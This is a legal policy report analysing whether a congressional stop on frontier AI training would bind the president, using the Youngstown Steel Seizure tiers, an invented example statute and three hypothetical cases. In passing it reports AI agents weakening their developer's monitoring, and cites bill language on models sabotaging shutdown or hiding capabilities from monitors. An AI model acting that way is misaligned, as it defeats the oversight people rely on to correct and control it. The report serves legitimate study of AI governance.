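# The Youngstown test and whether a law halting AI training binds the president as commander in chief

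## What would a law that stops AI training say, and whom would it bind?

American courts use the Youngstown test to decide whether a president had the legal power to act. Justice Robert Jackson wrote it in 1952, in the Steel Seizure case (*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*), and the result depends on whether Congress had authorised the president's act, had been silent about it or had forbidden it. No court has applied the test to a law that halts AI training, because Congress has never passed one. Whether such a law would bind the president has to be inferred from older cases, on subjects such as steel mills and wartime detention.

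Congress might order a halt to the training of the most capable AI models, and the president might reply that national defence requires the training to continue. In this report, a stop statute is an Act of Congress that orders such a halt or lets an official order one, and the stop power is the legal power to order the halt. Who would prevail depends a good deal on the wording of the Act, who is doing the training and whether the country is at war.

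### What Congress makes and what the president commands

A federal statute begins as a bill, which the House of Representatives and the Senate must both pass in the same words. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it by sending it back with objections. If the president does neither while Congress is in session, the bill becomes law unsigned. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, and a law passed this way has the same force as one the president signed.

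A veto is hard to override. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, an override takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat. But a president can also inherit a stop statute from a predecessor, or sign one and later regret it.

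Article I of the Constitution lists the subjects Congress may legislate on. One is commerce among the states and with foreign nations, the usual basis for federal rules on business. Congress also has the power to declare war, to "raise and support Armies", to maintain a navy and to make rules governing both. No appropriation for the army may run longer than two years, and officials may draw money from the Treasury only if a statute appropriates it.

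Article II makes the president "Commander in Chief of the Army and Navy of the United States", and of the state militias while they are in federal service. The clause does not list the commander's powers or provide a rule for conflicts with statutes. Article II also requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". A president who continued AI training despite a stop statute would rely on his command of the armed forces, and opponents would cite his duty to execute the laws. The override claim is the argument that the president's war powers allow him to disregard an otherwise valid statute.

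Prosecutors can enforce a statute by bringing charges if it carries penalties, or someone can ask a federal court for an injunction, an order requiring a particular party to do something or stop doing it. A judge can grant a short temporary order within days, a preliminary injunction while the case goes on, and a permanent one at the end. An injunction binds the parties, their officers and employees, and anyone who knows of the order and helps them evade it. Those who disobey are in contempt of court, and the judge can fine or jail them.

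### What a training run is

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers stored on computers. To train one, a developer feeds it text, images or tasks, measures how far its output falls short, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve it. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this over weeks or months. Developers save copies along the way, so halting training need not destroy the work done up to the last saved copy.

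The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* uses "frontier models" to mean highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. Frontier training is then the computing run that produces a new model at least as capable as the best then existing. That standard rises as the technology improves, which makes it awkward for a law meant to interrupt a run, since nobody knows for certain how capable a model will be until the developer has trained and tested it. A legislature can instead set a threshold in arithmetic operations, which an inspector can check from the number of chips and the hours they run. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as developers learn to get the same capability from less computing.

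Private companies do most frontier training today. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field in the United States, and Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models, according to the Center for American Progress. Each company raises the money, hires the engineers and decides when a training run starts. When the government is a customer, it can refuse to buy, but it has no chain of command through which to give the company's engineers orders. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare 2026) recounts how Anthropic insisted in contract talks in February 2026 that the Defense Department not use its Claude model to govern autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of citizens. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts, and the dispute went to court.

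In a government-led project, a department sets the aim, pays for the work and owns the result, though contractors may supply most of the staff. For example, the Energy Department owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, and contractors run them. Such a project depends on money that Congress appropriates. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for October 2026 through September 2027, and that annual bill includes the money for military research and development. Congress therefore has a power over a government project, through the budget, that it lacks over a company spending its investors' money.

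A government-led frontier project is plausible. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic, in the papers for its stock market listing, told investors that some proposed legislation could nationalise frontier AI systems or require their shutdown. The executive branch already treats frontier models as a defence matter. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to agency staff, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A president who told Congress that the armed forces needed the next model could cite that policy.

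### Four ways to write a stop

Congress could ban large training runs from the moment a stated event occurs, such as a model copying itself to machines outside its developer's control. Because Congress would have made the decision in advance, nobody in the executive branch would have to order the halt. Someone would still have to establish that the event happened, and a statute that leaves this open would likely lead to disputes over the facts.

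Or Congress could say that an official "shall" order a halt on finding a danger listed in the statute. An official who made the finding and then withheld the order would break the law. But a reluctant official could put off making the finding for a long time.

If the law says an official "may" act, the official can choose not to. A president who wants training to continue then has little need to defy anyone, because an official who agrees can lawfully leave the power unused. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 gives the Commerce Department this kind of choice. As Lau and colleagues describe it, the department could ask a federal court to block a model, and a judge would decide. The department could ask only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, and the harm would have to stem from a bioweapon,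 a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The last form gives a board a veto over large training runs. A run needs the consent of several members, or the members may vote to end one already under way. Congress might give members fixed, staggered terms so that no single president appoints them all, though how far it may shield them from the president is a separate constitutional dispute.

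### An example statute and three cases

It helps to have one text to test arguments on. The following is invented, including the office it mentions. It joins a flat ban to an official's certificate:

> The Director of AI Safety in the Department of Commerce shall certify publicly when an AI model has shown any danger sign listed in this Act. After a certification, no person may begin or continue a training run larger than the size fixed in this Act. "Person" includes every federal department and agency, the armed forces, and anyone working for them under contract. The prohibition lasts until a later Act of Congress lifts it.

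Suppose the list of danger signs includes a model acting to disable the systems that monitor it. Such a sign could realistically appear. According to Lau and colleagues, OpenAI reported on 20 October 2026 that its own AI agents had taken steps to weaken the company's monitoring while doing internal coding work.

The Act defines "person" because courts ordinarily read that word, standing alone, as leaving out the federal government. It has no exception for war and no clause letting the president waive the ban for national security, though Congress could have added both. The Director decides only whether a danger sign has appeared. Once the certificate is issued, the ban takes effect under the Act itself, and neither the Director nor the president can undo it. The ban covers new training but not the use of existing models, so the armed forces could keep using whatever models they had on the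 day of the certificate. The Act has no provision on whether the president may dismiss the Director.

Three situations put this text under different degrees of strain.

- Case A is a private company's training run. The company is half-way through when the Director certifies a danger sign. The president declares that national defence needs the finished model and tells the company to carry on.
- Case B is a government project in peacetime. The Defense Department is training the model in its own data centre, with contractors' engineers and appropriated money, and the president orders the Secretary of Defense to continue.
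- Case C is the same project under the same order, during a war that Congress has authorised.

The statute covers the training run in all three cases, but they differ in who would be breaking the law and on whose instructions. In case A, it is a company outside the armed forces, whose best defence is that the president told it to. In case B, it is federal officials and their contractors, acting on an order from the president as commander in chief. Case C adds an enemy and a vote of Congress to fight it, and the president will argue that this vote also authorizes the means of winning.

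### The law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted nothing like the example statute, nor any other law that regulates the training of frontier models. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, but the request failed, as it does whenever a single senator objects (Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

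The proposals have since become stronger. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious frontier bills under consideration at the start of December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require a licence to release a model, which happens after training is over. The AI Kill Switch Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act are also still bills.

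The federal government does have Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. An executive order is a president's written direction to the executive branch. It needs a basis in the Constitution or a statute, and the next president can revoke it, as Trump did with President Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office. Under section 3 of Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing of the development or release of new models.

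Even this order met resistance. Trump called off the signing of an earlier version in May, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the earlier draft had a 90-day window and describes the draft as about as modest an intervention as the government could put on paper. When the final order came out, the White House stressed that it was not overseeing all new models (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

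The scheme may not be voluntary in practice. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for clearance to release the model broadly. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, calls the result a de facto licensing system that Congress has not explicitly authorized. That label fairly describes how releases went that summer, but it does not apply to training. The export controls cut off access to finished models, and nothing in the June order allows an official to halt a training run.

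Later federal measures come closer to regulating training, but they too are voluntary. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The same day he signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). In October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, according to Lau and colleagues.

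Some states have gone further than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier developers, which the American Enterprise Institute compares in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Florida has tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. But a state cannot regulate the federal government's operations unless Congress consents, so these state measures would not reach cases B and C. The only actual halt to frontier training was by OpenAI, which paused training of its most capable models on 25 September 2026, as Lau and colleagues report. No federal statute required the pause.

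## What did the Steel Seizure case decide, and how does Jackson's test work?

The Youngstown test comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), a U.S. Supreme Court case that grew out of a pay dispute in the steel industry. The seven opinions in the case differ sharply on the law but hardly at all on the course of the dispute. President Harry Truman had sent troops to Korea in 1950 without a declaration of war from Congress, and they were still fighting at the end of 1951, when the steel companies' contracts with their workers expired. The steelworkers' union gave notice of a strike but held off while the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal agency that helped hold down wartime inflation, reviewed the dispute at Truman's request. In March 1952 the board recommended a settlement, which the union accepted and the companies rejected. The union then called a national strike for 12:01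 a.m. on 9 April.

A few hours before the deadline, Truman signed an executive order directing the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the United States. Truman named no particular statute and relied on "the Constitution and laws of the United States" and his position as commander in chief. He justified the seizure on the ground that nearly every weapon the troops used contained steel. He reported it to Congress the next morning, and in a second letter, on 21 April, he wrote that Congress could reject it. Congress neither approved the seizure nor ended it.

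### The statutes Truman passed over

Truman could have used any of three statutes. One of them, the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, let him appoint a board of inquiry and then ask a court to forbid the strike for up to 80 days, after which he had to report to Congress. His lawyers argued that the union had already waited 99 days voluntarily, so a further delay would achieve nothing. Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* attributes his refusal to use the act mainly to politics.

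Under the Selective Service Act of 1948, Truman could have placed compulsory orders for defence steel and seized any plant that failed to fill them. This could have been quick. Justice Tom Clark found that in September 1918 the government had served such an order on a Pennsylvania firm and seized its plant the same day. The Defense Production Act of 1950 also allowed the government to take property through condemnation, a court process in which the owner receives compensation. The government's lawyers called this process too cumbersome for the crisis.

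None of these statutes allowed the president simply to seize an industry to stop a strike, and Congress had considered and rejected giving him that power. While Congress was writing the Taft-Hartley Act, a member of the House proposed an amendment letting the president seize any industry where a stoppage threatened public health and security. The House voted it down by more than three to one. In the Senate, Robert Taft explained that Congress could pass a specific law if a real national emergency came.

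### The claim of inherent power

The companies sued Sawyer in the federal district court in Washington. Holmes Baldridge, an assistant attorney general, told Judge David Pine that the president had acted on inherent power, which comes with the office rather than from a statute, and that courts could not control how a president used it in an emergency. According to Milestone Documents, Baldridge acknowledged only two limits, elections and impeachment. Reporters soon asked Truman whether he could seize newspapers and radio stations on the same theory. He replied that in similar circumstances a president has to do whatever is best for the country.

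Pine ruled against the government and ordered Sawyer to give up the mills. He accepted that a strike might do great damage, but he thought a court would do more harm by recognising a claim to unlimited executive power. The court of appeals suspended his order the same day, and the Supreme Court took the case at once.

The government's argument there was somewhat more careful. Solicitor General Philip Perlman said that the power to seize the mills followed from the president's Article II powers taken together and from what earlier presidents had done. He said he was not relying on the powers that come with a declared war. The White House had reason for confidence. Korman, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, notes that most of the justices were Truman's friends or former allies, and that practically nobody expected him to lose. Justice Clark had even suggested using inherent powers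 in a memo he wrote as Truman's attorney general.

On 2 June 1952, less than eight weeks after the seizure, the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, with Clark in the majority. Time magazine called the decision a full victory for Pine. Truman obeyed and returned the mills to their owners. According to the encyclopedia entry *Steel Seizure Case*, the workers then went on strike for nearly eight weeks. The strike stopped the production that Truman had argued must continue during the war.

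### Why the justices disagreed

Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that the president's power to issue an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself." The government conceded that no statute authorised Truman's order. Black saw the order as lawmaking, which Article I gives to Congress, because it set out a policy, gave reasons for it and told an official to write further rules, as a statute does. The cases on commanders' powers concerned "day-to-day fighting in a theater of war", and Black held that even a broad view of the theatre of war did not cover a labour dispute inside the United States. Earlier presidents might have seized businesses without a statute, he reasoned, but Congress had not lost its lawmaking power as a result.

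Justice Felix Frankfurter joined Black's opinion but thought the question was more complicated. In a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result, he argued that long practice can help determine what the Constitution means. If presidents have done something openly for generations, and Congress has known and never objected, a court may treat the practice as a "gloss" on executive power. His example was *United States v. Midwest Oil*, a 1915 case in which the Court allowed the president to withdraw public land from sale, as presidents had done 252 times over 80 years.

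Frankfurter then counted the seizures and found nothing like that record. Since 1916 Congress had authorised seizures at least 16 times, always with limits. President Wilson had acted under statutes, or claimed to. Franklin Roosevelt seized twelve plants or industries before Congress passed a wartime seizure law in 1943, but existing law covered three of these and six others came after Congress had declared war. That left three comparable cases, all between June and December 1941.

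Justice Frankfurter gave most weight to the 1947 vote, in which Congress considered giving the president this power and chose not to. He thought that choice was as decisive as a written ban. He also thought it beyond argument that Truman could not have issued the order if Congress had expressly forbidden it. That remark matters more than his history for a law halting AI training, because such a law would be an express prohibition.

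The rest of the majority gave differing reasons. Justice William O. Douglas reasoned that a seizure obliges the government to pay the owner and only Congress can raise the money, so only Congress can authorise the seizure. Justice Harold Burton relied on the procedures that Congress had laid down. He did not need to decide what the president could do in an imminent invasion or attack, or whether the commander in chief could give such an order to a nation mobilised for total war or about to face it. Clark's view was the most favourable to the president. He believed that the Constitution gives the president extensive authority in a grave emergency, and more the graver it is. But he thought this authority applies only where Congress has not prescribed what to do, and in this case Congress had.

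Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton. He began with the Korean War's demand for steel. The Secretary of Defense had sworn that a stoppage would cut weapons production immediately. Military equipment took 84 per cent of the output of some alloy steels, and most of the ammunition made with the mills' steel was going to Korea. Congress had voted $130 billion for defence and military aid since the war began, and had passed laws to hold prices down. In Vinson's view Truman was executing those laws, since a strike would have wrecked the weapons programme and letting the companies raise prices to avert one would have wrecked price control. He listed presidents from Washington onward who had acted first and told Congress afterwards, and he accused the majority of a "messenger-boy concept" of the presidency.

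Even so, the dissent gives limited help to a president who wants to defy a statute. Vinson stressed that no law prohibited the seizure and that Truman had promised to accept whatever Congress decided. He did point out that in *Midwest Oil* the president had acted against a statute that opened the land to buyers. But that president had withdrawn the land to preserve it until Congress could consider a new law. A president who kept a training run going despite the example statute would be acting after Congress had decided the question.

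### The three tiers

Justice Robert Jackson also joined the majority in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* and wrote separately. He had been Roosevelt's attorney general, and he admitted that the experience had shaped his views more than the usual legal materials. He started from the idea that a president's powers grow or shrink according to what Congress has done. He then offered a "somewhat over-simplified grouping" of situations, now usually called tiers or categories.

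- In tier one, Congress has allowed the president's act, by what Jackson called "express or implied authorization". The president's authority is then "at its maximum", because he has all his own powers plus "all that Congress can delegate". If a court strikes down his act even then, it usually means that the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
- In tier two, Congress has neither granted the president the authority nor denied it. He has only "his own independent powers" to fall back on. But Jackson saw "a zone of twilight" here, where the president and Congress may both have authority, or where nobody is sure which of them has it. Congress's "inertia, indifference or quiescence" may sometimes enable him to act, or even invite him to.
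- In tier three, the president acts against the "expressed or implied will" of Congress. This puts his power "at its lowest ebb", since all he has left is "his own constitutional powers minus any constitutional powers of Congress over the matter".

The word "implied" appears in both tier one and tier three, so Congress can permit or forbid something without saying so expressly, and a judge may have to work out which it did. Implied authorisation is permission that a court finds in a statute that does not mention the president's action. Truman's case is an example of implied prohibition.

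Jackson placed the steel seizure in tier three by ruling out the other two. He ruled out tier one because the government admitted that it had no authorisation. He ruled out tier two because Congress had already covered the seizure of private property with three statutory policies, and Truman's method was inconsistent with all of them. The seizure would have fallen in tier one if the House amendment of 1947 had become law, and in tier two if Congress had never legislated on strikes or seizures. In tier two, the war and the looming shortage might well have counted in Truman's favour.

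### How the subtraction works

The tier-three formula is easier to follow with two lists. Let P be everything the president may do under the Constitution without help from a statute, and let C be everything Congress may regulate by statute. The lists overlap. For example, the Constitution gives both branches powers over the armed forces. In tier two the president can use all of P, but in tier three he keeps only the part that lies outside C.

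A court using this formula rules against the president if the act is outside P or inside C. A statute puts the case in tier three, but the court subtracts only Congress's constitutional power over the matter, so a statute that exceeded that power would take nothing away from the president.

The president can win in tier three only if Congress had no power to pass the law he is disobeying, at least as applied to him. Jackson wrote that a court can uphold him there "only by disabling the Congress from acting upon the subject." If a court held that Congress cannot halt a military training run, Congress could not do so under the next president either. Jackson therefore wanted judges to be cautious about any claim to a power "at once so conclusive and preclusive." Lawyers now call a presidential power preclusive if Congress may not limit it even by a clear statute. The Supreme Court upheld one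 such power, the recognition of foreign governments, in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). The override claim succeeds only if the president has a preclusive power that covers AI training.

Jackson's example was the removal of officials, as the law stood in 1952. Roosevelt had tried to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission, and the Court held that Congress could restrict removals from that kind of body, so subtracting Congress's power from the president's left him with none. For ordinary executive officials, the Court had held that only the president had the power of removal, so a statute restricting it took nothing away from him.

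Neither list includes the size of the emergency. The government's undisputed sworn statements about ammunition, alloys and atomic energy showed that the country needed steel, but not which branch had the power to get it. Jackson thought that the framers knew about emergencies and had chosen to make no special provision for them, except to allow the suspension of habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention in court) during rebellion or invasion. He suspected they foresaw that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies." He cited Weimar Germany, where governments suspended constitutional rights more than 250 times in 13 years before Hitler had them suspended permanently.

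Jackson's alternative was for Congress to grant emergency powers by statute, as it often had. In 1939 the attorney general had counted 99 such grants. On this reasoning, a president's belief that a halt to AI training endangers the country gives him a strong case for asking Congress to lift it, but not the power to lift it himself.

### What Jackson wrote about the commander in chief

Perlman had argued that because Truman could send troops to Korea on his own authority, he could also seize the means of supplying them. Jackson thought no doctrine could be "more sinister and alarming" than one that let a president expand his control at home by committing the country's forces abroad. He assumed that Korea was a war in fact, without deciding whether it was legally one, and still found no power to seize the mills.

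Jackson wrote that the commander-in-chief clause puts the armed forces under the president's command but does not make him "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants." He pointed to the Constitution's text, which leaves raising and supplying the forces to Congress. Even in wartime, the Third Amendment lets soldiers take over a private house only "in a manner to be prescribed by law." If a commander needs a statute to take a house for his troops, it would be odd if he could take the steel industry without one.

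One of Jackson's remarks bears directly on government-run AI training. He wrote that Congress cannot deprive the president of command, but that it also makes the rules for governing and regulating the forces, and through them "may to some unknown extent impinge upon even command functions." He did not say how far those rules could go.

Jackson would give the president "the widest latitude of interpretation" when the president commands the armed forces against the outside world for the country's security. He would not give that latitude when the president turns them inward because of a lawful economic dispute rather than a rebellion. The steel case was easy by this standard because the mills were in the United States and privately owned.

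Jackson's opinion is harder to apply to the example statute. In case A the president is telling a private company to ignore a law, and Jackson's remarks count heavily against him. In cases B and C the data centre, the money and the order all belong to the government, so nothing is being seized. The president will say that he is equipping his forces to face a foreign enemy, while his opponents will say that he is spending public money on a project that Congress has forbidden, inside the country. Both can quote Jackson, who expressly declined to define the full scope of the power of command.

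He did give an example of a president who respected a limit on military equipment. In 1940 Roosevelt wanted to send Britain old destroyers and some new small patrol craft called mosquito boats. Jackson, then his attorney general, advised him that one statute allowed the transfer of the destroyers if they were not essential to American defence, and that another prohibited the transfer of the boats. Roosevelt sent only the destroyers.

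The dissenters could also quote Jackson's own earlier defence of a seizure. Roosevelt seized an aircraft plant in California in June 1941, six months before the United States entered the war, and Jackson defended the seizure as resting on "the aggregate" of the president's powers. Perlman made much the same argument in 1952. Jackson answered that the cases were different. The aircraft company had contracts to supply the government, its plant held government property, its owners had all but consented, and a statute already authorised the seizure of plants that refused defence orders. In any case, he added, he would not let his "earlier partisan advocacy" bind him as a judge. His answer is fair, but it is also a reason for caution about relying on what a president's lawyers say while they work for him.

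### How one justice's opinion became the test

Lower courts must follow the opinion of the Court, which in 1952 was Black's. A concurrence by a single justice binds nobody. But Black's opinion had less support than the vote suggests. Four justices joined it, while Clark agreed only with the result. The encyclopedia article *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)* points out that only Black and Douglas insisted that a seizure needs specific authority in a statute or the Constitution. The other seven either rejected that rule or declined to commit themselves to it. Frankfurter and Burton left open what a president might do if Congress had not dealt with the subject, as did Jackson with his "zone of twilight". Clark and the three dissenters thought that a president could sometimes act without a statute.

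Jackson's scheme accommodated most of these views. A judge who cares about long practice can weigh it in tier two, and one who cares about statutes can use them to decide which tier applies. The scheme also suits a government in which presidents constantly act under broad or vague laws, which Black's division between making and executing law does not describe very well. It became binding when later majorities adopted it, notably in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), written by William Rehnquist, who had been Jackson's law clerk in 1952. Milestone Documents prefers Black's opinion and calls it perhaps the final word on restraining presidential power. That may be right as a statement of principle, but the Supreme Court now uses Jackson's concurrence as its framework.

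### Two objections

Critics complain that the tiers sort cases without deciding them. In tier three, a judge must subtract Congress's powers from the president's, but the test doesn't define either set of powers. Two judges can agree that a case belongs there and still disagree about who wins, if one of them thinks that the president alone has power over the subject. Tier two is even vaguer. Jackson expected the result there to depend on "the imperatives of events and contemporary imponderables rather than on abstract theories ..."

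This is largely true, and Jackson more or less admitted it when he called the grouping over-simplified. But the tiers do determine how much each side has to show. In tier one, "the strongest of presumptions" supports the president, and his challenger has to overcome it. In tier three, the president must establish that Congress could not legislate on the subject, which is far harder than showing that his policy was sensible or urgent. That burden decided the steel case, because no one could seriously argue that Congress lacked power over industrial strikes and the seizure of factories. A ban on military AI training would be harder to decide, because a judge would have to determine what belongs to the command of the forces and what belongs to their supply and regulation.

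The other objection is that the choice of tier depends on how a judge interprets Congress's silence. No statute in 1952 said that the president could not seize a steel mill. Frankfurter, Burton and Jackson inferred a prohibition from the procedures Congress had enacted. Frankfurter also relied on the amendment the House rejected, and Burton on Taft's explanation to the Senate. Vinson found no prohibition in the same material. He noted that the companies had conceded that the Taft-Hartley procedure was optional. Congress had since passed the Defense Production Act, under which Truman had his board handle labour disputes, and in 1951 the House had voted 217 to 113 to let the board keep that job. Vinson also thought it strange to conclude that Congress opposed seizures when the whole defence programme was at stake, if it had authorised them for less important purposes.

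A rejected bill is especially hard to interpret because it can serve as evidence for either side. In 1941 Congress turned down another proposal to authorise plant seizures, which some opponents had called unnecessary because the president already had the power. Congress's inaction in the weeks after Truman wrote to it is also ambiguous, since it might mean consent, disagreement or a wish to leave the matter to the courts. A president can act alone, while Congress has to pass a statute to object and will probably have to override a veto. If courts treat silence as permission, presidents will gain power simply because Congress finds it hard to act.

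Jackson offered no solution to that, writing that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers." The best reply to the objection is that Congress can put its prohibition in a statute. In 1952 the justices had to infer Congress's wishes from committee reports, floor speeches and a failed amendment, because the Taft-Hartley Act did not mention seizure. A statute that names the forbidden act and the officials who must not perform it leaves far less to infer, although a president's lawyers can still look for permission in some other law.

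## Which tier would a stop statute fall in?

A stop statute puts the president in tier three only if it forbids what he is doing. If it leaves his project out, or if another law permits the project, he can rely on Congress's silence or even its approval, without claiming the power to override the statute. His lawyers will therefore first check whether the ban covers the federal government, whether it requires a halt or merely allows one, whether it has a national security exception, and whether another act of Congress permits the project.

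### Whether the ban covers the government

Many federal prohibitions begin with the words "no person". The Dictionary Act, which defines common words for all federal statutes, lists individuals, companies and associations as persons, but not governments. Courts presume, based on this definition and ordinary usage, that "person" excludes the sovereign (the government that makes the law).

The Supreme Court applied the presumption in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). Return Mail held a patent on a way of handling undeliverable letters and accused the Postal Service of using it without paying. A patent statute let "a person" who did not own a patent ask the Patent Office to reconsider it, and the Postal Service did so and won. The Court held 6–3 that the Postal Service had no right to ask. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that a federal agency is not a "person" unless something in the statute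 affirmatively shows that Congress meant to include it. The patent laws used the word at least 18 times, sometimes including the government and sometimes not, and she concluded that this mixed usage did not show that Congress meant to include agencies here. The three dissenters concluded from the same provisions that it did.

A stop statute that banned training by "any person" would therefore probably leave the Defense Department free to train in case B. But the presumption can fail when a law is meant to prevent a harm that officials can cause as easily as anyone else. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), federal agents had tapped telephones to catch liquor smugglers, although a 1934 statute provided that "no person" could intercept and disclose a call. The Court held that the ban covered the agents. Opponents of a military training run would cite *Nardone* and argue that a dangerous model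 is just as dangerous when the government owns it. The president would answer that equipping the armed forces is an established function of government, and that general words in a statute should not take it away.

The aftermath of *Nardone* is less encouraging for those opponents. In May 1940 Roosevelt told Jackson, his attorney general, that the Court could not have meant its ruling to apply to grave matters of national defence, and he authorised wiretaps of suspected spies.

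In case B, a contractor is a company, so the word "person" covers it even if it doesn't cover the department that hired it. To avoid the statute, the department would have to train the model with its own staff or persuade a court that the contractor was acting only on the government's behalf.

The example statute's definition of "person" avoids most of this, but it does not list the president. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Court declined to treat the president as an "agency" under the general statute on reviewing agency decisions, because Congress had not expressly named him. Leaving the president out of the definition of "person" probably makes little difference, since he would not be operating the chips himself and everyone who did would be a "person" under the Act.

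### Permission to stop and a duty to stop

Under a statute providing that an official "may" order a halt, nothing is forbidden until the official issues the order. In case A, the company needs no permission to do something lawful, so the president needs no legal authority to encourage it. In case B, the president needs authority to spend public money on the project, but he can cite the appropriation. That would put him in tier one if Congress appropriated the money for this kind of work, and at worst in tier two.

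Once the official orders a company to stop, the company breaks the law by continuing, and a president who tells it to continue is acting against an order backed by statute. But the official can usually withdraw the order, so the dispute is then about who controls the official, a separate constitutional question.

The word "shall" in a statute binds an official less than it seems to if the official has to make a finding first. Courts also hesitate to make agencies enforce the law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of unapproved drugs in executions, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce, although Congress can change this by giving the agency guidelines it must follow.

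The example statute uses the word "shall", but its ban takes effect only when the Director issues the certificate. Until then, the president is not in tier three, no matter how obvious the danger sign is.

### Exceptions for national security

A president who uses a waiver that Congress wrote into the statute is in tier one. Such waivers are common in environmental law. The federal hazardous waste statute expressly covers federal agencies, but it lets the president exempt a government site for up to a year at a time if he finds this is in "the paramount interest of the United States". In 1995, while workers from a secret air base near Groom Lake, Nevada, were suing over the burning of toxic waste there, President Clinton exempted the base from any waste law that would have required disclosure of classified information. Later presidents renewed the exemption. Clinton did not have to claim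 that the commander in chief could ignore the statute.

A limited waiver can also weaken the legal case of a president who goes beyond it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 allows the government to wiretap without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war. Because Congress considered war and set a 15-day limit, it is hard to argue that war suspends the rest of the statute.

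If a statute has no exception, courts will rarely add one. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped a federal agency from finishing a dam that would have wiped out a small fish, the snail darter. The Endangered Species Act required all federal departments to ensure that their projects did not jeopardise a protected species. Congress had spent more than $100 million on the nearly finished dam and had kept funding it after the fish was protected. Six justices still held that the Act applied as written and that the appropriations had not repealed it. Congress exempted the dam by name the following year.

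That favors a stop statute aimed at a half-finished government project, but the dam was civilian, and the agency did not claim any constitutional power to build it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have proposed a law that would let the government shut down AI systems. The 13 July draft of their *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines "covered incidents" to include a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, a model hiding its abilities from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. After finding that such an incident has occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security "may order" the company to take proportionate action. A company that disobeys faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

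Under the bill, the Secretary's measures "may include" stopping the model from running, ending users' access, suspending particular accounts and shutting the system down, but the list does not mention training. A government lawyer could argue that "may include" leaves the list open, and that another part of the bill mentions cutting the computing power allocated to a system. The company would still have the better argument, because an order has to respond to an incident involving an existing system, and the run in case A is producing a new one. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that current proposals leave it dangerously unclear who may use a kill switch and what it turns off.

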